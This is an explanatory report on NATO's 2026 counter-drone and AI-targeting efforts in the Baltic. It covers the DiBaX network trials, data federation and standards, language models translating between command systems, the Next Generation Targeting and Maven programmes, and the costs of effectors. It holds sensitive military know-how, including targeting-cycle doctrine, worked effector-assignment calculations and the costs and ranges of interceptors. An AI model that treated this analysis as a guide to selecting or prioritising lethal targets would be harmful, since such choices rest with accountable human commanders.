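ACT has its own fusion project, MEDUSA (Multi-Domain Exploitation and Data Unification from Sensor Arrays). It combines data from drones, radars and other sensors for NATO command systems, identifies degraded or falsified inputs, and shows users the quality and confidence of the data, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Three ACT Initiatives Turning Innovation into Operational Capability* (2026). ACT expected a first validation in a realistic scenario by summer 2026. In the announcement, it promises a picture without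 "ambiguity, inconsistency, or operational uncertainty", which no fusion method can deliver. A more realistic aim would be to show commanders how uncertain a track is, and MEDUSA's confidence levels seem suited to that.

Once the track is on the common operating picture, other command posts can receive it, provided that a network reaches them.

### The digital backbone

In the backbone that DiBaX tests, networks carry the data, and data services store it, process it and control who may read it. Programs request information from one another in fixed ways, called interfaces.

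5G has been central from the start. It offers armies commercial equipment at commercial prices, enough capacity for video, and short delays. A unit can also run its own small 5G network without a public operator. LMT and the Latvian armed forces and defence ministry opened their military 5G test site in November 2020. Defense Advancement's *Europe's First 5G Defense Testbed Receives New 5G Networks* (2022) reported that Nokia and Ericsson had each added a standalone network there, with a core that does not depend on older 4G equipment. DiBaX grew out of ACT's 2021 open call for partners able to support complex network tests. Latvia was among the first to respond, and the memorandum behind the cooperation dates from 2022, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Latvia to Host NATO's Largest Digital Backbone Experimentation in October* (2025).

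The early editions were mainly about whether such networks could serve soldiers at all. By 2023 the organisers were also moving computing power closer to the users. Defense Advancement's *NATO Holds 5G Operational Experiment in Latvia* describes how Amazon's cloud services ran in that year's trials on small deployable servers connected over LMT's 5G networks. On a battlefield, a server in a vehicle or tent can keep processing data when the connection to a distant data centre fails. The 2024 edition concentrated on 5G and satellite links. That month LMT also hosted a separate EU-funded demonstration of 5G at sea, in the air and on land, which the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *5G COMPAD showcases several 5G network deployment scenarios in a Global Demonstration* (2024) covers.

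*NATO test drives a new digital backbone* (Gifford, 2025) reports that the organisers ran 15 use cases on the networks in 2025, up from two at the first edition. Technicians mounted ruggedised 5G kits on military vehicles, a first for DiBaX. Drones flew between Estonia and Latvia to test permissions, data sharing and the handover of control at the border. In another trial, a civilian airship and a long-range Latvian military drone simulated one Baltic state reinforcing another's surveillance. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Improving Interoperability across Domains through Advanced Communications* (2025) lists "plug and fight" as a goal of that edition, meaning that forces from different countries should be able to connect and share data in near real time. Handing over control at a border depends as much on procedure as on radio, and these flights are a good way to find out which of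 the two causes the delay.

An airborne relay, such as the airship at Ādaži in 2026, extends the network because radio links, like radar, reach farther from a height. On flat ground, two vehicles with antennas 3 metres up lose their direct line of sight at about 14 km. A relay 300 metres above them can keep a line of sight to each from up to 78 km away. But many users then depend on one slow aircraft, which wind can ground and an enemy can attack.

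Network delay is a small part of the problem when the target is a slow drone, although ACT asks for networks with little delay. A message sent through a geostationary satellite takes roughly a quarter of a second, during which a Shahed flies about 12 metres. If an officer spends two minutes reading the same warning out over the telephone, the drone flies 6 km. Most of the gain in early warning therefore comes from removing the telephone call. Fast links matter more for steering an interceptor in its last seconds and for sending live video.

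On 18 November 2026 NATO (2026) released a public summary of its first strategy for next-generation communication networks. NATO says these networks make it possible to fuse counter-drone and sensor technologies. The strategy covers 5G and 6G, satellites, optical links and digital radio, and addresses the risk from untrusted suppliers, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO publishes first Alliance-wide strategy for next-generation communication networks* (2026). Defence ministers had endorsed the strategy in June, and NATO was still working on a plan to carry it out.

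### Jammed and broken links

The network has to work in wartime, and Russian jamming is already routine on the eastern flank. NATO's Alliance Digital Strategy calls for critical services to follow the PACE principle (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency), meaning that each service should have four ways of working, preferably ones that do not fail for the same reason. A unit might use 5G first, then a satellite link, then a slow military radio, and finally a field telephone. Irish Tech News reported that in an earlier trial with LMT, troops and a ground robot switched from a tactical radio network to 4G and 5G. ACT's aims for DiBaX 2026 include resilience against threats in several domains at once, and having NATO's own communications troops run and maintain the backbone. The second aim matters because a network that needs the manufacturer's engineers on site will probably not survive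 the first week of a war.

Tracks suit bad connections because they are small. A position, a speed, an identity and a time fit into a few hundred bytes, whereas video needs at least a million bits a second. A well-designed system drops video first and keeps sending tracks.

If the last link fails, each command post still has its own sensors, but the tracks it received from others start to go out of date. After a minute without updates, a drone flying at 50 metres a second could be anywhere within 3 km of its last known position. A display that keeps showing it as a single symbol on its old course would mislead an officer more than an empty screen would. The software should show the track's age and a margin of error that grows with it.

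Jamming can also disrupt tracking while every link still works. Many sensors and mobile networks set their clocks by navigation satellites, and the interference that sends drones into the Baltic states can block that signal. The clocks then drift apart, and different sensors' detections of the same object no longer match. Good local clocks delay this drift but add cost.

### Sharing without surrendering control

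NATO has chosen a federated approach over a single air-defence network with one database for all members. Each country keeps its own sensors, software and databases and publishes selected information to the others. Labels attached to the data show who may use it, and the receiving system checks them. The Alliance Digital Strategy calls for common data spaces that still preserve "national data sovereignty, autonomy and accountability".

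The approach has military as well as political advantages, because no single centre's loss would blind everyone and countries can keep using equipment they have already paid for. US Army commanders make a similar case for the data backbone of the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, NATO's defence plan for the region. They argue that allies could share data freely and still control their own operations (Adamowski, 2026, *US Army officials want unique ‘data backbone’ to power NATO eastern defense*). The test that Rozouvan reported, in which targeting data would pass between at least two countries by the end of 2026, was to use this backbone.

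NATO's digital strategy only advises member states, but its rules become mandatory for a country that joins a federated network for a NATO-led operation. To receive other countries' tracks, a country must meet the common technical conditions.

Governments are fairly willing to share finished tracks because these reveal little about the radar behind them, though mistakes are harder to find when a federation exchanges only tracks. Raw detections would let an ally recheck the match and avoid counting one sensor twice, but they also show how well the radar performs and where its coverage ends.

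Secrecy rules may be a bigger obstacle than the radios. ISS Tracker's *NATO governance policies need updating* quotes Major General Lynch, a NATO officer, who pointed out that information has to reach commanders across 32 national classification systems. Mivy James, chief technology officer of the British defence ministry, told Gifford at DiBaX in 2025 that sharing sovereign data securely was "one of the biggest technical challenges that we still face". She wanted later editions of DiBaX to demonstrate such sharing more fully.

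National systems can be connected on a smaller scale. The 1 German-Netherlands Corps commands troops from 12 nations using one operational picture, to which each nation contributes from its own systems, according to Systematic. The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it makes the command software that NATO chose for its land forces. A corps headquarters also has more time to prepare its connections than a border post facing an unexpected drone. Other federations are being built alongside NATO's. Ruitenberg (2026), in *EU project to link battlefield sensors advances after 8-nation live test*, describes a project led by the French company Thales as one of several European efforts to share tactical data. If the federations develop separately, someone will later have to connect them.

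### Agreed standards

Nearly 100 companies came to the Latvian tests. If each had brought one product, and every product had to exchange data directly with every other, engineers would have needed up to 4,950 separate connections. With a common format, each product needs only one adapter, for a total of up to 100. This reduction is the basic argument for standards, and it grows with the number of systems.

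NATO's main instrument is the standardisation agreement, or STANAG, which records that members agree to implement a standard "in whole or in part, with or without reservation", in the definition that Janes quotes. STANAG 4817, for example, sets out a common architecture and standard interfaces for controlling uncrewed systems, including those at sea. Other standards fix the content of messages. A standard for track messages might set metres a second as the unit of speed, specify what altitude is measured from, and list the permitted identities. Federated Mission Networking, a further set of specifications, describes what national networks need to connect from the first day of an operation.

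The definition allows one country to implement a standard in part and another with reservations, so both can comply and still fail to understand each other's messages. Manufacturers may also use different versions of a standard, or leave out an optional field that someone else's software needs. NATO therefore tests the products together. At the yearly CWIX event in Poland, NATO Allied Command Transformation puts more than 600 systems through "try-fail-fix" cycles over three weeks.

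Speed is the other difficulty. It often takes years for experts from many countries to agree on a standard, governments to accept it, and companies to build it into their products, while a drone maker may update its software every few weeks. Lynch called for "common interfaces that don't require bespoke integration" whenever a new partner or source joins. ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal* also argues that standards must keep up as weapons depend more on software, and warns that if the standards rest on American software, Europe will gain interoperability but become dependent on that software. Buying the same product everywhere carries a similar risk. Systematic says more than 20 NATO members already use its command software, which makes it easier for them to exchange data but also gives one supplier a good deal of influence over the format.

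### Letting AI translate

At FUSE, NATO explored using AI to integrate different C2 systems and create a common operational picture, which could be faster than the standards process, according to Shephard's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement*. Cazalet also lists AI that makes C2 systems interoperable among the main things he saw there. Without a standard that defines messages in advance, an AI translator would have to work out their meaning from existing messages and manuals.

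A language model could help translate messages between two systems in two ways. In the first, engineers give the model both systems' manuals and a set of sample messages. The model proposes which fields in the two formats correspond, then writes the conversion code and some tests. Engineers check the result and install it. An ordinary program then does the translating, and the same message always produces the same output. In the second, the model translates each message as it arrives. This can handle formats that nobody prepared for, and free text such as an officer's typed report, but it adds delay, and the model may translate two identical messages differently.

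The installed program seems clearly better for tracks, because their format rarely changes during a battle and engineers can test the code before anyone relies on it. Live translation makes more sense for free text, if the original stays visible beside it.

Either method can damage a track without producing an obvious error. The following cases are illustrations:

| Part of the message | Possible mistake | Result |
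|---|---|---|
| Speed | The translator takes knots for km/h | A drone flying at 180 km/h appears to fly at 97 |
| Altitude | It takes height above sea level for height above ground | A drone 100 m above a 200 m hill appears to be 300 m up |
| Time | It takes Latvian winter time for universal time | The report bears a time two hours in the future, and the receiving software may reject it |
| Identity | It turns "suspect" into "hostile" | The track gains a certainty that no sensor supplied |
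| Confidence | It fills an empty field with a typical value | An invented number looks like a measurement |
| Source | It drops the sensor's identifier | The receiving system may count one sensor twice |

Mistakes in speed and time are the least worrying because simple checks can catch many of them. Software can reject impossible values, and the organisers can fly a friendly drone that records its own position and compare that record with the translated track. Identity is harder to translate because if one system has six identity categories and another only three, "suspect" may have no correct equivalent. Somebody must then decide which error is less dangerous. A language model will usually produce an answer anyway, so it would be safer to make it leave the field empty and alert a person.

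One popular check is to translate a message into the other format and back, then compare the result with the original. This catches lost fields but misses errors that cancel out. For example, if the translation software treats knots as km/h in both directions, the final speed will match the original.

ACT can still reasonably hope to save time. AI is good at limited, testable programming tasks such as writing an adapter between two documented formats, and a model can draft one in minutes or hours. When a manufacturer changes its software, engineers can generate a new adapter and run the old tests again. The time saved will depend on the quality of the manuals and how long the checking takes.

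NATO Allied Command Transformation divides interoperability into technical, procedural and human parts, and using AI to translate between data formats addresses only the technical part. Even with perfect translation, governments would still have to agree on whether a Lithuanian officer may receive a classified Latvian track and what either country's crews should do on receiving it.

AI does not remove the need for standards either. If companies used it to connect every pair of products directly, they would again have thousands of connections to test separately. It would be more useful for connecting each product to one NATO format. The digital strategy already calls for standards that machines can read and test with little or no human help. Such standards would precisely define what a model has to produce, and engineers could check its work against them. The committees would still have to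 decide what "suspect" means, but they would no longer have to wait for every manufacturer to rewrite its software by hand.

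## How is AI meant to speed up targeting?

A shared track shows commanders where an object is and what it probably is. They still have to decide whether to attack it, with what, and on whose authority. NATO hopes AI can shorten the work before this decision. The time saved depends on the target, because a staff may study a fuel depot for days, while a crew has only minutes to respond to a drone.

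### NATO's targeting cycle

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* describes targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each. A target can be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual, such as an online account. The response doesn't have to be an attack with weapons, since jamming and information campaigns also count. The commander's staff works through six phases:

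| Phase | Work | Main output | Possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Guidance | The commander sets objectives within the sets of targets that NATO's governing council has approved | Targeting annex to the operation plan | Searching plans and earlier guidance |
| 2. Target development | Intelligence staff identify and locate possible targets; a board validates them | Lists of valid, restricted and protected targets | Sorting reports, recognising objects |
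| 3. Capabilities analysis | Specialists compare lawful ways to achieve the effect and estimate unwanted harm | Draft list of priorities | Matching effectors to targets, estimating collateral damage |
| 4. Decision and assignment | The commander approves the priorities and allocates forces | Approved list, which serves as an order | Ranking targets |
| 5. Planning and execution | Units plan their missions and carry them out | Orders to individual units | Monitoring, revising assignments |
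| 6. Assessment | Staff compare the results with the aim | Advice on further action | Comparing evidence from before and after |

The commander normally chairs the validation board in phase 2, with support from operations staff, intelligence staff and legal advisers. Some objects go on a no-strike list because law or policy protects them. For certain sensitive targets, the commander also needs approval from NATO's strategic level or from national governments. Listing a target as valid does not in itself make an attack lawful, and the doctrine requires a legal assessment before any engagement.

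### Where AI could help

Staff spend much of phase 2 going through satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and typed reports to work out which of them concern the same object. The doctrine calls for five basic facts about each possible target: its identification, location, function, significance and description. A language model can extract these facts from free text, draft the file and group reports that seem to overlap. It should also preserve the origin of each report, because two reports that repeat the same informant are no better evidence than one.

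Image recognition software can do some of the work of searching images for targets. A program trained on labelled pictures marks each object it finds with a label and a score. If staff lower the score needed to trigger an alert, the program will alert them to more real vehicles but also raise more false alarms. The original Maven software did this kind of work for the US military, scanning hours of surveillance video, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*.

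However, recognising an object is not enough to identify it as a target. NATO uses "positive identification" to mean reasonable certainty that something is a valid military objective, and it has two components, function and location. A picture can show where a lorry is, but staff will usually need other evidence to learn whether it carries shells or flour.

To rank targets, someone must decide how much each criterion counts. Suppose a staff scores targets from 0 to 10 for importance and urgency. A fuel depot gets 8 for importance and 2 for urgency, and a mobile launcher gets 6 and 9. If importance counts for 80 per cent of the total, the depot comes first, by 6.8 points to 6.6. If the two count equally, the launcher comes first, by 7.5 to 5. Software can recalculate such a list for thousands of targets whenever new information arrives, but the weights should come from the commander's guidance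 in phase 1. If a programmer sets them, or a model infers them from old decisions, the commander may not notice that the priorities were chosen by somebody else.

The doctrine describes collateral damage estimation as approximating the casualties and damage that an operation might inadvertently cause. A program can make this estimate from a map of nearby buildings, the expected reach of a weapon's effects and the number of people likely to be present. AI could speed this up by finding buildings missing from the map. The number of people is usually the least reliable input. If a building holds 40 people by day and 2 at night, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being hurt, the estimate is 4 casualties by day and 0.2 at night, so a program that used the wrong time of day would be wrong by a factor of 20, however fast it ran.

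After an attack, staff have to judge whether it worked. The doctrine separates physical damage from loss of function and from the effect on the enemy's wider system. AI is well suited to comparing pictures from before and after an attack, but this mainly shows physical damage. A radar station with a hole in its roof might still be working, and a receiver listening for its signals would provide better evidence than the picture. If staff wrongly believe that the radar survived, they may attack it again and put anyone nearby at risk a second time. The doctrine also includes a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties, which often requires reports from the ground.

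### Days for a depot, minutes for a drone

In deliberate targeting, staff plan attacks on known, validated targets, to be carried out at a fixed time or on call. In dynamic targeting, they deal with targets that turn up too late for this, usually within the current 24-hour period. They may still have to finish developing and validating these targets, but faster. Under NATO doctrine, commanders may have to accept a higher risk for a few time-sensitive targets.

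Some fights happen too fast for either method. The doctrine calls these combat engagements, and they must still follow the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, which set out when military units may use force. Self-defence falls outside the targeting cycle. Shooting down an attack drone generally resembles these cases more than a planned strike. There is no time for a validation board to meet while the drone is in the air, so governments and commanders have to settle most of the questions in advance: who may give the order, against which targets, and over which areas.

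When the target is a depot, AI can save analysts days of searching and drafting, and they usually have time to check the result. AI can also save minutes or seconds in matching detections and comparing effectors against a drone, but operators have little time to check its output. A tool that performs well in one setting may therefore be a poor choice for the other. The Latvian trials involved both settings. In May, NATO Allied Command Transformation expected NGT and LCI-X to demonstrate offensive and defensive capability together in a partly live, partly simulated event.

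### What Next Generation Targeting aims for

The main aim of NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) for NGT is to cut the time from information to decision by more than 50 per cent. On its project page, ACT says NGT "will" do this, but in a May 2026 article it calls the cut a "strategic goal". The second wording is better because ACT was still planning tests at the CWIX interoperability event in June, at the Bold Quest exercise in September, and in Latvia in October.

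Neither document states how long decisions take now, for which kind of target, or when timing starts and stops. A cut of more than half could mean going from four days to less than two for a depot, or from ten minutes to less than five for a drone. The May article refers to delay "across the targeting cycle", which suggests that ACT wants savings in several phases, but the article does not break the saving down by phase.

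ACT's average could also fall without hard decisions getting any faster. Suppose nine easy decisions take 10 minutes each and a hard one takes 60, for an average of 15 minutes. If software cuts the easy ones to a minute each but doesn't speed up the hard one, the average falls by 54 per cent to 6.9 minutes, which would meet the target. ACT could avoid this problem by publishing separate times for easy and hard decisions, along with the share of decisions that turned out to be right.

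NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) also describes a system that can reduce 10,000 potential targets to a prioritised list of 1,000 critical engagements. This too is an aim, and ACT does not say what period the figure covers or what makes a target "potential". If the 10,000 include several reports of the same vehicle, some of the reduction would come from merging duplicates. If they are 10,000 separate military objects, the software would be setting aside 9,000 of them, and its error rate in doing so would matter a great deal.

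Some reduction of this kind is necessary. If the numbers apply to a single day and a legal adviser spends ten minutes on each target, reviewing 10,000 targets would take about 1,670 hours, or 70 advisers on duty around the clock. Reviewing 1,000 would take about 167 hours, or seven advisers. But ACT also expects NGT to shrink staffs and let them validate more targets. If half as many people validate twice as many targets, each target gets a quarter of the human attention it gets now. This would do no harm if the software had only removed drudgery, but the published aims don't address whether people under such pressure would still catch its mistakes.

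ACT's most ambitious plan is to feed the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and legal thresholds into the automated system. Some rules translate easily into software. If an object is on the no-strike list, the program can block its nomination. If a target is restricted, the program can show what the restriction is, how long it lasts and who may lift it, all of which the doctrine already requires staff to record. NATO's Maven system already includes a simple rule of this type. According to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Maven's developers can attach a "not for targeting" label to a commercial satellite image, which keeps the image out of the targeting workflow. This should be more reliable than expecting a tired officer to remember the restriction, provided that someone has attached the label.

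A threshold for civilian harm is harder to automate because it depends on an estimate. If a commander may approve attacks with up to five expected civilian casualties and must refer anything above that to a superior, an estimate of four falls within the limit. But if the true figure could easily be anywhere from one to nine, the program should probably still refer the case upwards, and someone has to write that into the rule. Other legal tests cannot be reduced to a number. Proportionality requires comparing the expected civilian harm with the military advantage of a particular attack, which depends on the plan, the alternatives and what has already happened that day. Software can show the commander the relevant facts, but comparing harm with advantage is a matter of judgement.

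ACT's account leaves room for such judgements. ACT promises that human judgement will remain "the ultimate authority", and the project lead, Nora Malchin, described the aim as "accelerating decision without replacing judgement". ACT compares NGT with modern air traffic control, which gathers large amounts of information and highlights what matters most. The comparison fits the display but is weaker for the data, because nearly all airliners broadcast their identity to controllers, whereas military targets hide and sometimes use decoys.

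### Which delays can AI shorten?

A Shahed-type drone at 185 km/h flies about 3.1 km a minute. It covers 31 km in ten minutes and 15 km in five. Suppose that a radar detects such a drone 45 km from a power station, and that the defenders need ten minutes to launch an interceptor. The times in the table are invented, but the steps are typical:

| Step | Before | After | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
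| Match detections and form a track | 2:00 | 0:30 | Software combines the sensors' reports |
| Identify the object | 2:00 | 1:30 | Software suggests a type; a person checks the camera |
| Pass the track to the right command post | 2:00 | 0:15 | A data link replaces a telephone call |
| Compare the available effectors | 1:30 | 0:15 | Software calculates and ranks the options |
| Decide whether to fire | 1:30 | 1:30 | No change |
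| Send the order and launch | 1:00 | 1:00 | No change |
| Total | 10:00 | 5:00 | |

In the slower case, the drone is about 14 km from the power station when the interceptor takes off. An interceptor flying straight towards it at 250 km/h would meet it about 8 km from the station. In the faster case, the drone is still 30 km away at launch, and the two would meet 17 km from the station. The defenders might use the extra distance to make a second attempt if the first misses, or to wait until the drone is over open fields.

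More than a third of the saving comes from the data link, which needs no AI, so NATO could get some of NGT's benefit from DiBaX alone. A trial that introduced both at once could also easily lead people to credit the wrong technology.

The last two steps take up a quarter of the time before the change and half of it afterwards. As software gets faster, the remaining human and mechanical steps make up a growing share of the total. Speeding up one part of a process can never save more time than that part took, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. ACT can therefore halve the time to decision only if the steps its software shortens take up more than half of that time today, which is another reason to want a baseline.

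If the officer also had to spend ten minutes reaching a minister for permission, for instance, the total would fall from 20 minutes to 15, a saving of only 25 per cent. The drone would reach the power station after 14.6 minutes, so the response would be too late either way. A government could remedy this without AI, through a political decision to delegate the authority in advance for certain areas and certain kinds of drone.

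AI can't make an interceptor fly faster, but it can choose a closer one. It also can't restore a lost communications link, where a spare radio would help more than a better model. Sometimes commanders have the information and permission they need and still decide to wait, as Polish commanders did in November 2026 with a drone over a populated area. Better software might have presented them with the same choice sooner.

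Deliberate targeting has fixed delays. If the validation board meets every morning, a model that finishes a target file at three in the afternoon instead of nine in the evening saves no time. A headquarters would have to change its timetable as well as its software. Analysts also have to wait for satellites to pass overhead, and a legal adviser still has to read each file, even if it is ready within minutes.

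### Choosing an effector

NATO Allied Command Transformation promises that NGT "optimizes an effector for every threat". Mathematicians call this type of task an assignment problem. Suppose that three drones are approaching and that the defenders have an interceptor drone, a gun and a missile, each of which they can use once. The first drone is heading for a power station, which the commander values at 10 points. The second, a faster type, is heading for a barracks worth 6 points, and the third for a warehouse worth 2. The table gives invented probabilities that each effector would stop each drone:

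| Effector | Power station (10) | Barracks (6) | Warehouse (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Gun | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Missile | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The software looks for the plan that protects the most value on average. In symbols, it maximises

Σᵢ Σⱼ vⱼ pᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

where vⱼ is the value of what drone j threatens, pᵢⱼ is the probability that effector i stops it, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the plan assigns that effector to that drone and 0 if it does not. Each effector can take at most one drone, and in this simple version each drone gets at most one effector.

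An officer in a hurry might use the best weapon against the most important drone. The officer would then use the missile against the drone threatening the power station, the interceptor against the one threatening the barracks and the gun against the one threatening the warehouse. On average, this protects 9 + 1.8 + 1.4 = 12.2 points out of 18. The best plan uses the interceptor to defend the power station and saves the missile for the drone threatening the barracks, which is fast and which nothing else is likely to stop. This protects an average of 8 + 5.4 + 1.4 = 14.8 points, though the power station is slightly less safe.

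The calculation can include rules by forbidding certain combinations of weapon and target. For example, a rule might forbid sending the interceptor against the first drone if they would meet over a village. The best remaining plan is then the hurried officer's, with 12.2 points. In this model, that is 2.6 points fewer than the best plan without the rule, so the commander can see how much protecting the village weakens the defence elsewhere.

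The best plan also depends on how much the commander values keeping the missile, which may be scarce tomorrow. If keeping it is worth more than 5.4 points, and keeping the other two effectors is worth nothing, the best plan is to save the missile and let the fast drone through to the barracks. This is mathematically correct, but few commanders would want to discover afterwards that the system had made this choice because of a number in a settings menu. A good system will therefore not always find "an effector for every threat", because it is sometimes better to save a missile than to use it.

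Three effectors can be assigned to three drones, one to each, in six ways, but with 20 of each there are about 2.4 billion billion ways. The Hungarian method, which dates from 1955, finds the best plan without checking every one, in a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. The problem becomes much harder if several effectors can engage the same drone, some may have to be held back for a second wave, and the situation changes while effectors are in flight. Programs can still find good plans quickly, but they cannot always prove that a plan is the best.

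Estimating the chance of stopping a drone is therefore harder than the optimisation, because that chance depends on the drone's distance and speed, the weather and jamming. AI could help estimate it from past engagements, but in an alliance some of the data may be missing because countries do not like to reveal how well their weapons perform. If the gun's true chance against the first drone is 0.2 and not 0.5, the best plan in this example does not change, but in a closer case a small error could change it. A useful display would show the best and second-best plans and how far apart they are.

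### ARTEMIS and Maven

NGT is a project for testing and connecting technology, and is related to two larger NATO efforts. ARTEMIS, the Advanced, Rapid, Targeting and Effects Mission Information System, is NATO's planned programme to modernise its joint targeting system. Maven Smart System NATO is a data and AI platform that the alliance already uses.

ARTEMIS is meant to support all six phases of the targeting cycle, across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. One of its four projects, described in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Advanced Target Development for Next NATO Joint Targeting Capability* (2026), covers the detailed preparation of a target. NATO wants tools that can locate a target accurately, propose a suitable weapon or other means, estimate the collateral damage, and help assess the results afterwards. Countries would share a minimum of information about their weapons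 and keep some of the classified data to themselves.

The document was a request for information, with answers due by 27 March 2026. ACT wanted to know which products existed and roughly what they would cost, and it made no commitment to buy any. NATO's governing council had approved the programme's development strategy, but the programme was only in the second of six stages, which run from the first idea to the end of a system's life. The NATO agency NCIA is to buy the equipment once the governments agree on it.

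NATO bought Maven much faster. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) announced that the agency and the American company Palantir had completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, for use in Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. The purchase took six months from the formal requirement, according to Breaking Defense, and NATO did not disclose the price. Palantir's platform began in 2021 as an offshoot of an image-recognition program also called Maven. It combines data from many separate databases into one that staff can search, and later versions added language models. An officer can look up a friendly unit's supplies and an enemy unit's position without going through several incompatible systems.

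According to SIGNAL Media, NATO's version of the platform moves data between the existing joint targeting system, the intelligence services' software and a program for operations centres. It so already supports parts of the targeting cycle. Citing *The Times*, 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* (2026) reported that NATO was using it to track Russian forces, analyse intelligence and plan operations.

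The system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. According to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), published by SHAPE, NATO's top military headquarters for operations, it met all of the command's requirements and received full security accreditation for NATO's classified network. The system can run AI models from different companies, including France's Mistral AI and the American company Meta. Other accounts, including Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026) and SIGNAL Media's, omit the word "technical". The distinction matters because a system can meet its specification before most of its users know how to use it well.

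Colonel Arnel David, who leads the eight-person team behind Maven, counted more than 10,000 users in mid-2026. In March the system was running at SHAPE and at the joint command in Brunssum in the Netherlands, and the joint command in Norfolk was to follow in April or May. Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, told Janes that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". There is also little about targeting in the published exercise results. The head of NATO's Joint Warfare Centre reported that Maven automated the scripting of Steadfast Deterrence 2026 and the simulated enemy's responses. This helps trainers but does not test whether the system picks the right targets.

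ACT does not mention Maven or ARTEMIS in its descriptions of NGT, nor does it mention NGT or Maven in its request for information on ARTEMIS. The most natural arrangement would be for Maven to supply the common data, NGT to test methods on that data and on national systems, and ARTEMIS to turn what works into permanent equipment, though NATO may plan something else. All three are meant to combine information from different countries, so there is a real risk that NATO will pay for the same functions more than once or that staff will have to copy targets between systems. Copying would add back some of the delay that NGT is supposed to remove.

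The people in charge also describe the human role differently. ACT emphasises judgement, while Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, head of AI in the Maven team, told SIGNAL Media that machines have to communicate directly with each other and that "the human can only get involved when they have to". He added that people should keep enough agency to change the outcome of a fight that is going badly. The two positions are compatible if Lubecke mainly meant moving data, where having a person retype coordinates adds no value and risks errors, but they are harder to reconcile if he also meant choosing targets.

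Another dispute concerns dependence on an American supplier. In October 2026, after restrictions on Ukraine's Starlink-based satellite service, the Palantir executive Louis Mosley said that neither his company nor the US government could switch Maven off. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) also reported that Germany and France had not adopted Maven for their own forces. The head of Germany's cyber command had called it "inconceivable" for a private company's employees to access the national military database. Mosley replied that customers could decide whether to involve Palantir's employees.

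NATO hosts the software on its own servers and decides when to install updates, so a sudden shutdown seems unlikely. A slower form of dependence is more plausible, because NATO still needs someone to write the updates, and an AI targeting system that stops improving will soon lose much of its value against an enemy who adapts.

European governments have come to different conclusions. Poland signed its own contract for Maven in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). In the same month, *Europeanising NATO* (ICDS, 2026), a brief from an Estonian defence institute, described the adoption of military AI in Europe as uneven and argued that Europeans must be able to use it, particularly advanced models, without the United States. If neighbours choose different platforms, NGT will have more to connect, which is reason enough for ACT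 to link existing systems rather than replace them.

### Forecasting drones and ranking artillery plans

ACT has also developed two more specialised AI models with the Ukrainian armed forces and the joint NATO–Ukraine centre in Poland. They presented both at a three-day seminar in Vilnius in October 2026, according to InternetUA, which cites Ukraine's defence ministry. Neither is officially part of NGT, but both are examples of how ACT might apply AI to narrower tasks.

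Model 32 helps to plan artillery operations using a unit's tasks, weapons, ammunition, firing positions and operational limits. It first discards options that are impossible because of supply, ballistics or the area a weapon can affect, then scores and ranks the rest. This resembles the assignment problem in optimisation. Filtering first makes sense because staff can more easily check why the model rejected an option than why it ranked one plan slightly above another. The Ukrainian ministry expects less manual comparison and faster planning, but the prototype is still in trials with its Ukrainian users.

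Model 13 uses past data, the weather and the current battlefield situation to forecast how heavily Russia will use drones near the front line, which types it will use, and where and when they are likely to appear. Commanders could save time by moving sensors and interceptor crews before the first drone is detected. Developers tested and refined the model on real data. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks*, describes it as ready to connect to the army's systems.

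The published accounts do not give the forecasting model's accuracy, and a single percentage would not be enough to judge it. If drones appear over a sector on nine days out of ten, a program that predicts drones every day will be right 90 per cent of the time but useless. A fair test would compare the model with a simple rule, such as predicting the same as the day before. It would also have to continue after the army starts using the forecasts, because Russian units may change their routes once they encounter interceptors.

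Such a model would not transfer easily to Latvia. Drones fly at the front line every day, but the Baltic states have had too few incidents for a model to learn much from. Many of the stray drones of 2026 were probably Ukrainian, so their timing depended largely on when Ukraine attacked. For those drones, a discreet warning from Kyiv would be a better forecast than any model's, if Ukraine were willing to give one.

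## Can cheap drones be stopped at an affordable price?

Ukraine already stops most slow, propeller-driven attack drones, many of them with interceptors that cost a few thousand dollars each. Newer jet-powered drones are harder to catch and more expensive to stop. But for a country like Latvia, which faces few drones, the price of each shot is a fairly small part of the total cost of defence.

### The main effectors

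The table compares the weapons and jammers that armed forces use or test against drones. The entries for guns and jamming show only the order of magnitude because models differ widely.

| Effector | Cost of one attempt | Reach | Weather | Chief limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone | $2,000–4,000 in Ukraine, more for some Western types | Usually 15 to 30 km | Rain and fog hamper cameras; cold drains batteries | Too slow for some jet drones |
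| Gun | Tens to thousands of dollars a burst | About 1 to 4 km | Fog hampers crews who aim by eye | Protects only a small area |
| Low-cost missile | Up to $100,000 | 1.5 km to tens of km | Depends on the type of seeker | Small stocks so far |
| Jamming | Little more than the electricity | A few km to tens of km | Little effect | Some drones resist it |
| Laser | About £10 | One to a few km | Fog, rain and dust weaken the beam | One drone at a time |
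| Microwaves | About 10 pence | About 1 km | Little effect | Short reach; may harm friendly electronics |

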